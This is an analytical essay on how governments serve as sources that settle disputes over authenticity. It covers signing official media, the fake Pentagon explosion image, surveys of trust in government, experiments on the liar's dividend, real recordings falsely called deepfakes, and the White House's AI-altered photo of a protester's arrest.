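# Government communication as an authenticity anchor: signing official media and abstaining from synthetic media

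## How people check that a statement or picture is official

Government communication is everything a public body tells the public in its own name, from tax letters and flood warnings to photographs of ministers and videos on social media. An official source is such a body, or a person speaking for it, publishing through a channel it controls. Official sources exist to inform, but when a doubtful picture or announcement circulates, many people also check whether the government has issued or denied it, and take that as the answer. An authenticity anchor is a source that people can rely on to settle such disputes.

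People increasingly have to check who published a picture, because looking for mistakes in it helps less than it used to. Synthetic media are images, audio or video that AI has generated or materially altered. The most troublesome kind is the deepfake, which realistically shows a person, place or event and could pass for a real recording. In *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed the image generators available up to 1 October 2026 and describe systems that render readable documents, keep the same face across a series of pictures and repair a flawed region on request.

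### Three questions in one

"Is this official?" combines three questions: whether this body issued the item, whether anyone has changed it since, and whether it is true. The answers can differ. A press release with the wrong casualty figure is false even if the ministry issued it and nobody has altered it. A passer-by's phone video of a real flood is true, though no government issued it. If a stranger crops out someone at the edge of an official photograph, the ministry issued the original but not the version in circulation.

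Provenance, the record of where a file came from and how it changed, helps answer only the first two questions. Wu and colleagues likewise note that valid credentials can document how a file came to exist but leave open whether the event in it took place. This matters because governments sometimes lie, and even perfect proof that a statement came from a ministry is not evidence that the statement is true. Such proof does establish who is responsible for the statement, so the ministry cannot easily disown it later.

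### Checks that rely on the channel

Nearly all the checks people use today test the channel an item came through rather than the item itself. The most familiar is the web address. The United States reserves addresses ending in .gov for public bodies, so a visitor to such a page has good reason to think a public body runs it. This check depends on the registry vetting applicants properly. In 2019 the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that a researcher had obtained a .gov address for a small Rhode Island town by filling in a form and posing as its mayor. The registry then began to require notarised signatures. More commonly, scammers put the letters "gov" early in a longer address, where they don't show that a public body owns it. Screenshots and forwarded photographs have no address to check.

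Singapore has a similar device for text messages. Since July 2024 its government agencies have sent almost all their texts under one reserved sender name, "gov.sg", which other senders may not use. This helps people who know the rule, but it doesn't cover phone calls, emails or chat apps, which impostors can use instead. New America's *Byting Back* (2024) describes fraudsters who pose as the Social Security Administration, the tax authority or the police. It also describes the robocalls of January 2024, in which a voice purporting to be President Biden told New Hampshire voters not to vote. Voters can't tell from an incoming call whether the White House placed it.

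Verified accounts on social media failed in a different way, because the platform changed what the mark meant. A blue check on Twitter (now X) once meant that the company had confirmed who held the account. After Elon Musk bought the company, anyone who paid for a subscription could have one, according to Michigan Public's *Fake viral images of an explosion at the Pentagon* (2023). Twitter kept a separate mark for government accounts, but readers had to know the difference. Even a correct mark doesn't protect readers when an intruder takes over the account. In January 2024, someone took over the real X account of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and announced that the regulator had approved certain Bitcoin funds, a day before it actually did.

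Journalists have an older method, which is to contact the press office. When the fact-checking site Check Your Fact asked about a reported explosion at the Pentagon, a spokesperson replied by email that the Pentagon's police force had no incidents to report that morning (*Image Claims to Show Explosion At Pentagon*, 2023). Few members of the public could get such an answer in time. The method also assumes that the press office knows the truth and is willing to tell it, and both are doubtful when a recording embarrasses the office's own minister.

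News agencies contact officials once on everyone's behalf. Dawn's *Viral photo of Pentagon explosion is fake, likely AI-generated* reports that the French agency AFP got its own denial from the Pentagon the same day. But newsrooms work under time pressure, and Marcelo (2023) reported for the Associated Press that news outlets outside the United States quickly picked up the false claim. People also impersonate news agencies, and one of the accounts that spread the Pentagon story posed as Bloomberg News.

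With all five methods, the proof does not accompany the item when people share it. Some governments have tried to attach the proof to the item. New America notes that Cambodia and Mexico have begun to put QR codes on government-issued documents so that the person holding one can check where it came from.

### The explosion at the Pentagon

On the morning of 22 May 2023, a Twitter post announced "initial reports" of a large explosion near the Pentagon, with a picture of black smoke beside an office building. The picture was almost certainly AI-generated, and the building was not the Pentagon. Accounts with paid blue checks shared it, including a fake Bloomberg account and the real account of RT, the Russian state news service, which later deleted its post. West Hawaii Today (2023) reported that the S&P 500 briefly fell 0.3% while Treasury bonds and gold began to rise, as usually happens when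 investors are frightened.

The Pentagon Force Protection Agency, which polices the site, and the fire department of Arlington County, where the Pentagon is, said in a joint statement on Twitter that there was "NO explosion or incident taking place at or near the Pentagon". Snopes noted that the fire department's account carried Twitter's special designation for government bodies. The county government then reshared the post. The posts contained only text, with no photograph of an undamaged Pentagon.

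The gap between the fake Pentagon photo and its debunking by local authorities was anything from 20 minutes to nearly an hour, depending on which post is counted as the start. *Fake photo used in claim that the Pentagon was attacked* (Kertscher, 2023) cites the *Washington Post* for a gap of 20 minutes between the tweet and the debunking, and puts the fire department's post just before 10:30 a.m. West Hawaii Today has the image spreading widely just after the stock market opened at 9:30. Markets recovered soon afterwards. By the next day, a man on Facebook who shouted as a joke that America was under attack was reading out the news that it was a hoax less than a minute later.

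The fire department's denial was only part of what discredited the claim. One Twitter user who had posted it backed away from it after eleven minutes. Nick Waters of Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public material, pointed out that the fence in the picture blended into the crowd barriers and that no other photographs or witnesses had turned up. But most people cannot spot visual signs of forgery, and for them the fire department's word was the most usable evidence available. It was credible under conditions that will not always hold: thousands of people could see the building and would have quickly exposed a lie, the department had no obvious motive to hide a fire, and nobody of any standing disputed its account.

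The case looks much less reassuring without those conditions. If the picture had shown an explosion inside a closed military base, or at an embassy in a city with few reporters, the public would have had little to go on besides the denial. Waters's two clues are also less reliable now. Wu and colleagues observe that one of Google's current generators accepts up to fourteen reference images and keeps five characters consistent, so a forger can supply a set of matching "witness" photographs. They conclude that agreement among images with a common origin is weak corroboration.

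### Four ways the anchor can slip

The Pentagon picture showed an invented event and did not imitate an official source, so the government was left to deny it. Wu and colleagues list similar cases, such as synthetic scenes of aircraft landing at a burning Beirut airport. In such cases, a government needs people to notice its denial quickly and believe it. Marking its own files in advance does not help, because the false picture was never presented as one of them.

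Imitation of the government is a separate, older threat, in which a forger uses the official name, voice or letterhead, as in the New Hampshire robocalls. New America reports the US Federal Trade Commission's finding that government impostors are among the most common scammers. Imitation is simpler to counter in principle than invented events, because it fails if genuine messages carry something the forger cannot copy and people look for it. Getting people to look is the harder part.

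The third threat is that someone dismisses a genuine recording as fake. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, Ferrara (2026) argues that as synthetic material spreads, audiences can reasonably default to suspicion, which makes "strategic denial and delay" more advantageous. Researchers call the benefit of falsely claiming that a recording is fake the liar's dividend. Officials are poorly placed to judge these disputes because they are often the people in the recordings.

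Governments can also make official pictures harder to trust by publishing synthetic media through their own channels, and the temptation to do so is real. Lovari and De Rosa (2025), in *Exploring the Challenges of Generative AI on Public Sector Communication in Europe*, interviewed leading communicators in European governments and EU institutions, who saw generative AI as a game-changer for producing content and delivering messages but worried about its ethics and about disinformation. Once an official account has posted AI-made pictures, viewers can no longer infer from a picture's official source that a camera recorded it, and they have to check that some other way.

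### How many people trust the source

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, runs the largest recent survey of trust in government. For its *Drivers of trust over time* (2026), pollsters asked people in 33 member countries "how much do you trust the national government?", on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). They did this mostly online and mostly between September and November 2025. On average, 40% of people answered 6 to 10, which the OECD counts as high or moderately high trust, 43% answered 0 to 4, and 15% chose the midpoint. A majority trusted the government in only eight countries.

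| Country | Share trusting the national government |
|---|---|
| Switzerland | 62% |
| Iceland | 59% |
| Norway | 57% |
| Mexico | 53% |
| OECD average | 40% |
| Chile | 26% |
| France | 22% |
| Peru (applying to join the OECD) | 20% |

The figures for France and Peru come from the OECD (2026) country notes on each country, and most of the others appear in the Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies*. The United States did not take part, but the Partnership, a nonprofit that works on the American civil service, asked Americans the same question in spring 2026. It found that 27% trusted the federal government, down from 33% a year earlier.

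Average trust figures hide a gap between people who voted for a governing party and those who did not. In the OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026), 54% of the first group trusted the national government, against 28% of the second. So when a government changes hands, many people who believed the old one may not believe the new one. The gap is smaller for bodies further from politics, at 15 points for the national civil service (up from 10 in 2021) and 12 points for the police.

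It matters a great deal which official speaks. In France, 22% trust the national government, compared with 51% for the national civil service and 65% for the police. A separate survey by the EU agency Eurofound, reported by Euronews (2026), found average trust scores on a ten-point scale of 3.6 for national governments, 4.8 for local institutions and 5.9 for the police. The Arlington fire department was probably a better messenger than the Secretary of Defense would have been.

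General trust is an imperfect guide to what people do with a suspicious picture. More directly, a 2025 survey of 48 markets by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, asked people what they would usually do when they decide to check something in the news online that they suspect is false, misleading or fake. In response, 38% named news outlets they trust, 35% official sources such as government websites, 33% search engines, 25% fact-checkers and 14% social media. People could give several answers, and they probably reported better checking habits than they have.

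The Reuters Institute's *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong* found that people with little formal education and people on the political right were less likely to say they would check a claim with official sources. So were the fifth of respondents who could not place themselves politically, 29% of whom did not know what they would do. The choice of source seems to depend on trust. About half of people in Denmark, Finland and Sweden, where trust in news is high, would check a claim with news sources, and fewer would in France, Italy and Spain, where trust is lower. The Institute also warns that official sources may not be honest brokers and may spread misinformation themselves.

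An authenticity anchor works only for people who have some trust in the source, and how much they need depends on the question. Someone who thinks the government lies constantly can still accept that a statement on its website is the government's, because that only requires trusting the website. To believe a denial, such as "there was no explosion" or "we never sent that letter", the same person has to take the government's word. Technical measures can do a lot to convince people that a statement is official, but rather little to convince them that it is true.

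### Three policies

Public bodies can protect or use up this trust in three main ways. The first is signing, in which the body gives each photograph or video a tamper-evident record of who published it and how it changed. The leading form is Content Credentials, which follows a standard from an industry body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Signing addresses imitation most directly, since a forger cannot produce the government's signature. The record also stays in the file after it leaves the official website, at least until something strips it out.

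An abstention rule commits a government body not to publish synthetic media, or certain kinds of it, in official communication. It needs no software and addresses the damage governments do to themselves by publishing such media. Its value depends on whether the body follows the rule and whether outsiders could tell if it broke the rule.

Under labelled use, the alternative to abstention, a government body publishes synthetic media with a visible statement that AI made or altered it. Officials can still use AI for cheap illustrations and quick translated videos, but the policy depends on each viewer seeing and understanding the label, which must stay visible when someone reposts the picture. A government can combine signing with either abstention or labelled use, but it has to choose between those two for each kind of synthetic media.

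## Real recordings dismissed as fake

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" in a 2019 article on deepfakes. It is the advantage a person gains from being able to dismiss a genuine recording as fake, the reverse of the Pentagon hoax, in which officials had to persuade people that a fake picture was fake. Chesney and Citron argued that a politician caught misbehaving on camera could hardly deny it before deepfakes, but can once the public knows that software can fabricate video, even if nobody has ever made a deepfake of that politician.

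Dismissing real recordings as fake can help or hurt officials. A minister can dismiss a genuine leaked tape, and the minister's opponents can dismiss a genuine official video.

### Why people might believe a false denial

A denial becomes more plausible as people come to think that fabrication is common. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) quantifies this effect for a recording that carries no signature and has passed a deepfake detector. It uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, to calculate the probability that the recording is genuine, and defines the liar's dividend as one minus that probability.

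Let f be the share of such recordings that people think are fake, m the share of fakes that the detector misses, and w the share of genuine recordings that it wrongly flags. Then:

probability genuine = (1 − f)(1 − w) ÷ [(1 − f)(1 − w) + f × m]

Suppose a detector misses 30% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings. If people think one recording in ten is fake, then out of every 1,000 they expect 855 genuine ones and 30 fakes to pass, so they would put the chance that a passing recording is fake at about 3%. If they think half are fake, they expect 475 genuine ones and 150 fakes to pass, and the chance rises to 24%. Only their estimate of how common fakes are has changed, so alarming news coverage can make real recordings easier to dismiss even where few fakes circulate.

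The calculation assumes an audience that wants the truth and has no side in the dispute, but political audiences often have one. The political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno (2024), who ran the first experiments on the liar's dividend, therefore distinguish two ways of making a false denial. One, which they call informational uncertainty, is to say that nobody can know what is real any more. They cite Alfonso Dastis, then Spain's foreign minister, who responded to images of police violence in Catalonia in 2017 by saying that he had seen fake photos dating back to 2012 and that people should be patient.

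The other strategy, oppositional rallying, is to blame the recording on enemies. When tapes surfaced of the American mayor Jim Fouts insulting women and Black people, he called them phony and accused his opponents of using them to hijack a Martin Luther King Day ceremony, although experts had confirmed that they were genuine. Rallying gives supporters a reason to stay loyal, and it doesn't depend on how common people think fakes are.

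### What the lie earned in experiments

Schiff and colleagues ran five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of one of four real incidents in which a politician had said something offensive or embarrassing. Two of the politicians were Democrats and two were Republicans, and none still held office. Most participants read about the incident, but some in two of the experiments watched it on video. In four experiments, some participants then read a statement the researchers had invented, in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation or the video a deepfake, using either informational uncertainty or oppositional rallying. The others read no reply. Everyone then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

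Among people who had read about the scandal, false denials raised support for the politician. Across the four experiments, creating uncertainty raised it by 0.17 standard deviations and rallying supporters raised it by 0.21. (A standard deviation measures how far people's answers typically spread, and political psychologists tend to call an effect of 0.1 small and 0.2 medium.) Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* reports that in one experiment, 44% of those who read no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a false denial. Support rose across party lines, with rallying raising it by 0.28 standard deviations among people from the politician's own party and by 0.17 among people from the other party.

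False denials of real videos mostly failed to raise support. In February 2021 neither kind of denial had a measurable effect. When the researchers repeated the experiment in November 2022 with 4,432 people, denials meant to create uncertainty failed again, but those meant to rally supporters raised support by 0.14. They could not say why. Between the two experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%. The second experiment also came just after the midterm elections, when party feeling runs high, and drew its participants from a different survey company. Wording may also explain part of the gap between text and video. A politician denying a text report only had to call the story untrue, while one denying a video had to say that somebody had fabricated it, which is harder to believe.

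The Bayesian account implies that a denial works by making people doubt the event, but the evidence for that is mixed. In three of the experiments, denials had no measurable effect on belief in the scandal. In the last one, Schiff and colleagues asked more precisely whether the politician "really said" the words, and denials lowered belief from 44% to about 36%. Denials did not lower trust in the media compared with silence, but only 23% to 33% of the people who read no reply trusted the media, so that trust had little room to fall.

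An experiment by Schiff and colleagues raises the question of whether AI gives liars anything new. In October 2021 they compared three replies to a scandal reported in text: an apology, a plain denial, and a denial that blamed misinformation. Blaming misinformation beat the apology by 0.10 standard deviations but beat the plain denial by only 0.06, which could easily be chance. Politicians have always been able to deny what they said, and this experiment doesn't show that blaming fake news works better. Schiff and colleagues note that plain denials may themselves have become more effective because the public now expects fakes.

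### A newer test with video

By 2024, fake videos were much better and the public had heard far more about them. Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, suspected that genuine video no longer protected against false claims of fakery as well as the American results implied. They also noted that participants had been somewhat familiar with half of the clips in those experiments, and familiar information tends to seem truer.

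Researchers showed people in Germany clips of two American state politicians whom hardly any of them would know: Dade Phelan, the Republican speaker of the Texas House of Representatives, and Robin Comey, a Democratic representative in Connecticut. Both clips were genuine and showed the politician slurring their speech. The researchers asked participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a statement calling the video a deepfake.

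Participants rated Phelan's leadership ability 4.39 on a seven-point scale after the deepfake claim and 2.97 after the apology. Comey's ratings were 4.07 and 3.01. The difference is about one standard deviation, around five times the gain that Schiff and colleagues found for text.

| Study | Evidence shown | Compared with | Gain from the false denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and colleagues, pooled, 2021–2022 | Text | Silence | 0.17 (uncertainty), 0.21 (rallying) |
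| Schiff and colleagues, February 2021 | Video | Silence | None measurable |
| Schiff and colleagues, November 2022 | Video | Silence | None (uncertainty), 0.14 (rallying) |
| Schiff and colleagues, October 2021 | Text | Apology | 0.10 (uncertainty) |
| Grohmann and colleagues, early 2024 | Video | Apology | About 1.0 (uncertainty) |

*Gains are in standard deviations. Schiff and colleagues measured support for the politician, Grohmann and colleagues measured perceived leadership ability.*

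The comparison with an apology probably explains much of this. A politician who apologises for being drunk at work admits to it, which should lower people's rating of their leadership. Without a group that read no reply, we can't tell how much of the gap came from the lie helping and how much from the apology hurting. Grohmann and colleagues suggest that future studies include such a group. They used an apology because it was the usual response to video evidence before deepfakes existed. That makes the experiment a fair test of whether a cornered politician does better by lying than by confessing, but not of whether the lie undoes the damage from the video.

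The American text experiments slightly complicate this explanation because the gain over an apology was smaller than the gain over silence. But those politicians were apologising for offensive remarks, which doesn't necessarily make anyone look incompetent.

Participants rated whether the clip was manipulated on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning undecided. After reading Phelan's apology, they gave his genuine clip an average of 4.09, so they were unsure about it even though, as far as they knew, he had admitted what it showed. The question included a definition of deepfakes, which may have made people suspicious. After the deepfake claim, the average rose to 5.21.

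Doubt about the video accounted for only about a sixth of the gain in leadership ratings. This is consistent with the mixed American results on belief. Some people seem to think better of a politician who fights back, even if the denial doesn't convince them. If so, proving that the recording is genuine, such as with a digital signature, would remove only part of the benefit of denying it.

The sample limits how far these results generalize. After exclusions it had 182 people, 63% of them students, and none could vote for either politician. Even so, the experiment makes it hard to keep treating video as nearly immune to false deepfake claims. Neither team has run a test after 2022 that compares a false deepfake claim about a video with silence. Such a test would show most directly whether the protection that video gave in 2021 has worn off.

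### Accusations from someone else

Sometimes someone other than the person in a recording calls it fake. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, tested what happens when a supposedly neutral party does so. They showed people in the Netherlands an authentic political video about the European Green Deal, the EU's climate programme, followed by a bogus fact-check. Some participants were told that the video contained misinformation, and others that it was a deepfake.

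Both accusations made the video seem less credible to participants, and the effect remained three days later, when 788 people took part again. It also appeared when the accusation came three days after the video. Participants' views on climate policy did not change. They found the deepfake accusation less believable than the milder accusation of misinformation.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the situation a government faces when strangers cast doubt on its genuine video. It suggests that a hostile account can make people doubt an official recording simply by posing as a fact-checker, although this may not change their opinions on the subject. Participants could not see replies from the government or objections from other fact-checkers.

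### Whether warnings make people doubt real video

Governments, newsrooms and schools regularly warn people about deepfakes. If the liar's dividend grows as people come to believe fakes are more common, these warnings could increase it.

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested a short warning that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said. In their first experiment, in 2020, an actor played a politician who wanted to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Participants saw either the real video or a deepfake of it, with or without the warning. On a seven-point scale, the warning raised suspicion of the deepfake by 0.5 points and of the real video by 0.73, and it did not help participants tell the two apart.

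The second experiment used a real clip of the Republican Mitt Romney promising in 2002 to protect abortion rights, an unusual position in his party. The warning raised suspicion by only 0.26 points, but the share of people who said that he had ever supported access to abortion fell by 14 percentage points. The warning was accurate and did not say that this clip was fake. An official who answers a leaked recording by saying that deepfakes are everywhere could therefore create doubt without lying.

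Later work finds a similar but smaller effect. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) showed some of their 897 Canadian participants a two-minute video on how AI tools can produce a fake news story about Vladimir Putin's conviction for war crimes. Everyone then judged eight news items, half of them genuine. Those who had seen the video had 16% higher odds of calling an item fake, and the increase covered genuine news as well as false. They were no better at telling the two apart. A second analysis, which measured each person's general leaning towards "fake", found no significant difference between the groups, so the effect is probably small. Most people may also have already heard such warnings by November 2023, when the experiment took place.

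More specific advice seems to work better. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, tested five kinds of lesson on 1,200 Americans. People who received no lesson spotted 61% of fake images. A written list of common errors raised that to 69%, and the same list with example pictures raised it to 74%. The other three lessons (an explanation of how image generators work, practice with feedback, and a game) did not help significantly.

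None of the lessons measurably increased doubt about real images, but the tests could not rule out an increase. For the written list, the results were consistent with anything from a four-point change in one direction to a six-point change in the other. Two weeks later, the gains in spotting fakes had disappeared. The lessons also taught people to look for visible mistakes, which current image generators make less often.

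Clearly labelling AI material may not stop people from doubting real recordings. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) showed some of their 100 participants videos plainly disclosed as AI-generated, while a control group watched ordinary videos. Both groups then watched human-made videos. Those who had seen the AI videos doubted the human-made ones more and were less confident in their judgements. The study was small and took place in one sitting, but governments that plan to publish labelled synthetic media should take the finding seriously.

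PoliSciData summarises an experiment in which partisanship strongly predicted how well people judged real political videos, but not how well they judged deepfakes. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports that even politically knowledgeable participants judged only about five of eight videos correctly, compared with the four expected from guessing.

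### Genuine official recordings that people refused to believe

Real disputes involve high stakes, loyal audiences and denials that go on for months, which survey experiments lack. But researchers can't tell from a case how many people the denial persuaded, because they can't observe the same country without it. Famous cases also may not be typical, since they are the ones that caused trouble.

The best-known case comes from Gabon. By late 2018, President Ali Bongo had been out of the country for more than two months after falling ill, and his government had said little about his condition. He looked stiff and oddly still in his New Year's address, and some of his opponents suggested that the video was a deepfake. On 7 January 2019, a group of soldiers seized the national radio station and attempted a coup, which failed within hours.

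*Face Deepfakes* (2025) describes the soldiers as claiming that the video address was a deepfake and that President Bongo was unfit for office or even dead. News reports of the soldiers' broadcast support a weaker version, that the address had reinforced doubts about his ability to govern. A genuine video of a sick man could have the same effect, and later forensic analysis found no sign of manipulation. Rumours of a deepfake may have fed the crisis, but the government's long silence about Bongo's health is at least as good an explanation.

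A speaker's own followers sometimes dismiss a real recording as fake. Ternovski and colleagues recount that when Donald Trump posted a video in January 2021 conceding the election, some of his supporters suggested that it was a deepfake. They trusted him and the video came from his own account, but they disliked the message. Hameleers and Marquart note that in March 2022 supporters of Ukraine pointed to a glitch near Vladimir Putin's hand in an authentic video and called him a hologram. Official sources sometimes invite such doubts by altering pictures, as Kensington Palace did in 2024 with a photograph of the Princess of Wales.

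War broke out in Sudan in April 2023 between the army and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group led by General Muhammad Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti. Supporters of the army spread the story that Hemedti had died. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) reports that they dismissed new footage of him as AI-made, or said it showed a double, a twin or a humanoid robot. Prominent politicians repeated the story of his death, although deepfake detection indicated that the footage was not AI-made.

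The Sudanese fact-checking group Beam Reports later surveyed people about the rumour. Of the 378 respondents who had seen a video of Hemedti after hearing that he was dead, 53% believed it was real, and the other 47% did not or were unsure. The survey can't separate the effect of the AI claim from that of the other stories, or from people's wish that he were dead. But few AI fakes were circulating in Sudan at the time, so the doubt can't have come mainly from experience of being fooled.

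*Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes how a real photograph from Iran was dismissed as fake. On 28 February 2026, US strikes hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The Iranian authorities reported about 170 dead, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves, and some opposition accounts run by Iranians abroad immediately called it AI-generated. Later verification confirmed that it was authentic.

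The government could not have settled this dispute. Its critics had heard it dismiss evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication for decades, so they had good reason to distrust a photograph that served its case. Verification by outsiders was more credible. It is unknown how many Iranians believed the accusation, because Alimardani and Rigot report posts from certain accounts, not survey results.

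The same distrust can get people killed if it leads them to dismiss a real evacuation order. During the attacks of June 2025, they write, many Iranians assumed that their government was exaggerating the death toll until they saw the damage themselves. They were also suspicious of Israel's evacuation warnings, which were often vague and sometimes arrived in the middle of the night. AI-made emergency alerts and imitations of official messages circulated alongside the real ones.

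### Officials who call real footage fake

In early September 2025, a video spread of someone dropping a black bag from an upper window of the White House. The press office told reporters that a contractor had been doing maintenance while the president was away, which implied that the video was real. Soon afterwards, President Trump told reporters that it was probably AI-generated and that the windows there do not open. He added that if something really bad happened, he might have to "just blame AI". The Associated Press reported the contradiction the same day.

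The video mattered little, and nobody seems to have measured whether the president's remark changed what people believed. The case still shows how an official source can fail as an authenticity anchor, since the White House gave two conflicting answers. The president also openly described the tactic of dismissing real recordings as fake, though as a possibility and half in jest.

Officials can also dismiss a real recording as fake by honest mistake. In 2021 police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of trying to get high-school cheerleaders thrown off their squad with a deepfake video of them vaping. Ternovski and colleagues report that forensic experts later found no evidence of manipulation, and that the arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye".

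Another Sudanese case shows that a politician's denial does not always work. In a recording leaked by July 2023, Mubarak Ardol and others spoke dismissively about the 2018 revolution and well-known political leaders. Ardol posted a "Joint Public Statement" that month saying that AI had made the recording. He pointed out that anyone's voice was now easy to imitate, even a dead person's. Mohamed reads this as a reference to Hemedti, in which case Ardol was using one false claim of fakery to support another.

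Mohamed classified 105 of the most-liked comments under the post and found that 91% rejected Ardol's denial and 2% accepted it. By comparison, 9% of the top comments under a post with an AI-made recording of the army's commander expressed trust in that recording. The largest group of those who rejected Ardol's denial thought his recording was too complex for AI, with overlapping voices, inside jokes and a navigation device talking in the background. Others wrote that his character was already well known, or that he was not important enough for anyone to bother faking.

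These comments come from people who chose to reply to a politician, and they are ranked by likes, so they don't measure what the Sudanese public believed. Mohamed warns against inferring beliefs from them. The commenters' best argument was that the recording had overlapping voices and background noise. That was decent evidence of authenticity in 2023, but it is weaker now because voice cloning has improved a great deal. If a politician made Ardol's claim today, fewer people would be sure that AI could not have made the recording.

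Genuine footage can still be effective, however. *It's Getting Harder but Not Impossible to Film, Verify and Preserve* (2026), by WITNESS, a group that helps people document human rights abuses, describes recent videos of confrontations and killings that contradicted official accounts and forced political and institutional responses. In those cases the public had stronger evidence than the word of the people in the recording, and officials could not get their own version accepted.

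## What official channels lose when they publish altered or AI-made pictures

People have some reason to trust photographs on a government account, because a public body caught faking one would be embarrassed. Once someone shows that the body did alter a picture, viewers have reason to doubt what the channel publishes next and what it published before, since probably nobody checked the old pictures.

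A press office gives people much more reason to doubt its honesty when it changes what a person in a photograph appears to be doing than when it brightens a dark image. A quick correction that includes the original limits the damage because outsiders can see exactly what changed. The government probably loses trust mainly among people who were undecided about it, since its firm opponents have little trust to withdraw and its firm supporters may not mind.

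### The arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong

In January 2026, protesters interrupted a Sunday service at a church in St Paul, Minnesota, where an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) official apparently serves as a pastor. Federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer who had helped lead the protest, the following Thursday, 22 January. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a photograph on X that showed Levy Armstrong with a neutral expression as an agent led her away.

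About half an hour later, the White House account posted what looked like the same photograph, but with tears running down Levy Armstrong's face. CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest* reports that the caption called her "a far-left agitator" and that Vice President JD Vance reposted the altered version. According to NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist*, the altered photo was highly realistic and had no watermark or other sign of editing.

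The change came to light quickly because an unaltered copy was already public. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) used image search tools to look for the earliest copy of each version, and traced the neutral one to Noem's posts and the tearful one to the White House's. A lawyer for Levy Armstrong who was at the arrest said that Levy Armstrong was calm and did not cry. Levy Armstrong released her own video of the arrest the next day. X users soon added a Community Note, a correction that users write and rate, to the White House post, describing the picture as "digitally altered" (PetaPixel's *The White House Publishes Manipulated Photo of Protester Being Arrested* (2026)).

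Automatic detection was much less useful. The Intercept first checked the picture for SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, and got a result indicating that Google's AI tools had been used on it. Later tests, run at Google's request, gave inconsistent results, and one classified the tearful picture as authentic. Google said it was trying to understand the discrepancy, and The Intercept revised its article and headline. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that the edit was probably made with AI, although it was not clear how.

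The strongest evidence against the White House's picture was another official picture, which Noem had posted. If she had posted nothing and nobody else had filmed the arrest, the public would have had to decide whether to believe the White House or the defendant's lawyer.

When CBS News asked whether the photo was altered, the White House press office sent a link to a post by Kaelan Dorr, the deputy communications director, which called the picture a meme and added: "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue." The White House did not apologise or blame a junior employee. Mediaite's *The White House Confirms It Altered Photo of Arrested Protester* recounts that the CNN fact-checker Daniel Dale treated the reply as confirmation that the picture was fake. The reply arguably harmed the account's reliability more than the edit did, because an isolated edit could have been a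 lapse, but Dorr told viewers to expect more of them.

Farid said that such posts make it harder for the public "to trust anything they share with us". In *Trump's use of AI images pushes new boundaries, further eroding public trust*, an Associated Press story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, Michael Spikes, a news literacy researcher at Northwestern University, argued that government has a responsibility to give people accurate information and that pictures like this erode trust in it. Ramesh Srinivasan of UCLA worried that officials who post such material give other powerful people permission to share unlabelled synthetic media. All three predict an effect on trust, but none cites a measurement of it.

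The picture could also have affected the criminal case. Jeffrey Lichtman, a defence lawyer, told The Intercept that some people might take the tears as a sign of guilt, and that he would try to use the picture as evidence of a political prosecution. Ron Kuby, another defence lawyer, doubted that a judge would dismiss the charges or impose any meaningful penalty over the picture.

### The case for memes

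Most of the examples that critics collect are so unrealistic that hardly anyone would mistake them for photographs. Index on Censorship's *Memes* (2025) describes a Homeland Security picture of alligators in ICE caps outside a prison, a White House poster of Trump and Vance in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, and a Labor Department image made to look like an old recruitment poster. Governments have long commissioned posters and cartoons, and using AI to draw them does not in itself mislead anyone.

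Alex Mahadevan, director of the media literacy programme MediaWise, sharply criticises the administration's AI output as propaganda, but he says it is designed to push a political message and not to deceive. Walter Scheirer of the University of Notre Dame told AFP that edited pictures of opponents could be seen as a modern version of newspaper political cartoons, but he also found "a notable lack of decorum" in publishing them through official channels (Khaleej Times' *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears*).

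Supporters also enjoy these posts. Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant who generally praised the White House's social media team, told the Associated Press that people who spend a lot of time online would instantly recognise the Levy Armstrong picture as a meme. Angry reactions also help a post to spread. A government that wants to reach people who ignore press releases has a reason to publish such posts, and an institution that bans all synthetic media from its official communication, as the EU institutions have, gives up that audience.

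The defence is weaker for the Levy Armstrong picture. Regular followers might have remembered a similar post from July 2025, when the White House account altered a photograph of Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman, so that he seemed to be crying over immigration raids. But that caption called him "Cryin' Jimmy", which made the joke clear, whereas the caption on the arrest picture presented a real event as news. David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that the word "meme" looked like an attempt to recast the arrest picture as a joke, and that the picture's purpose was "much more ambiguous" than that of the earlier cartoons.

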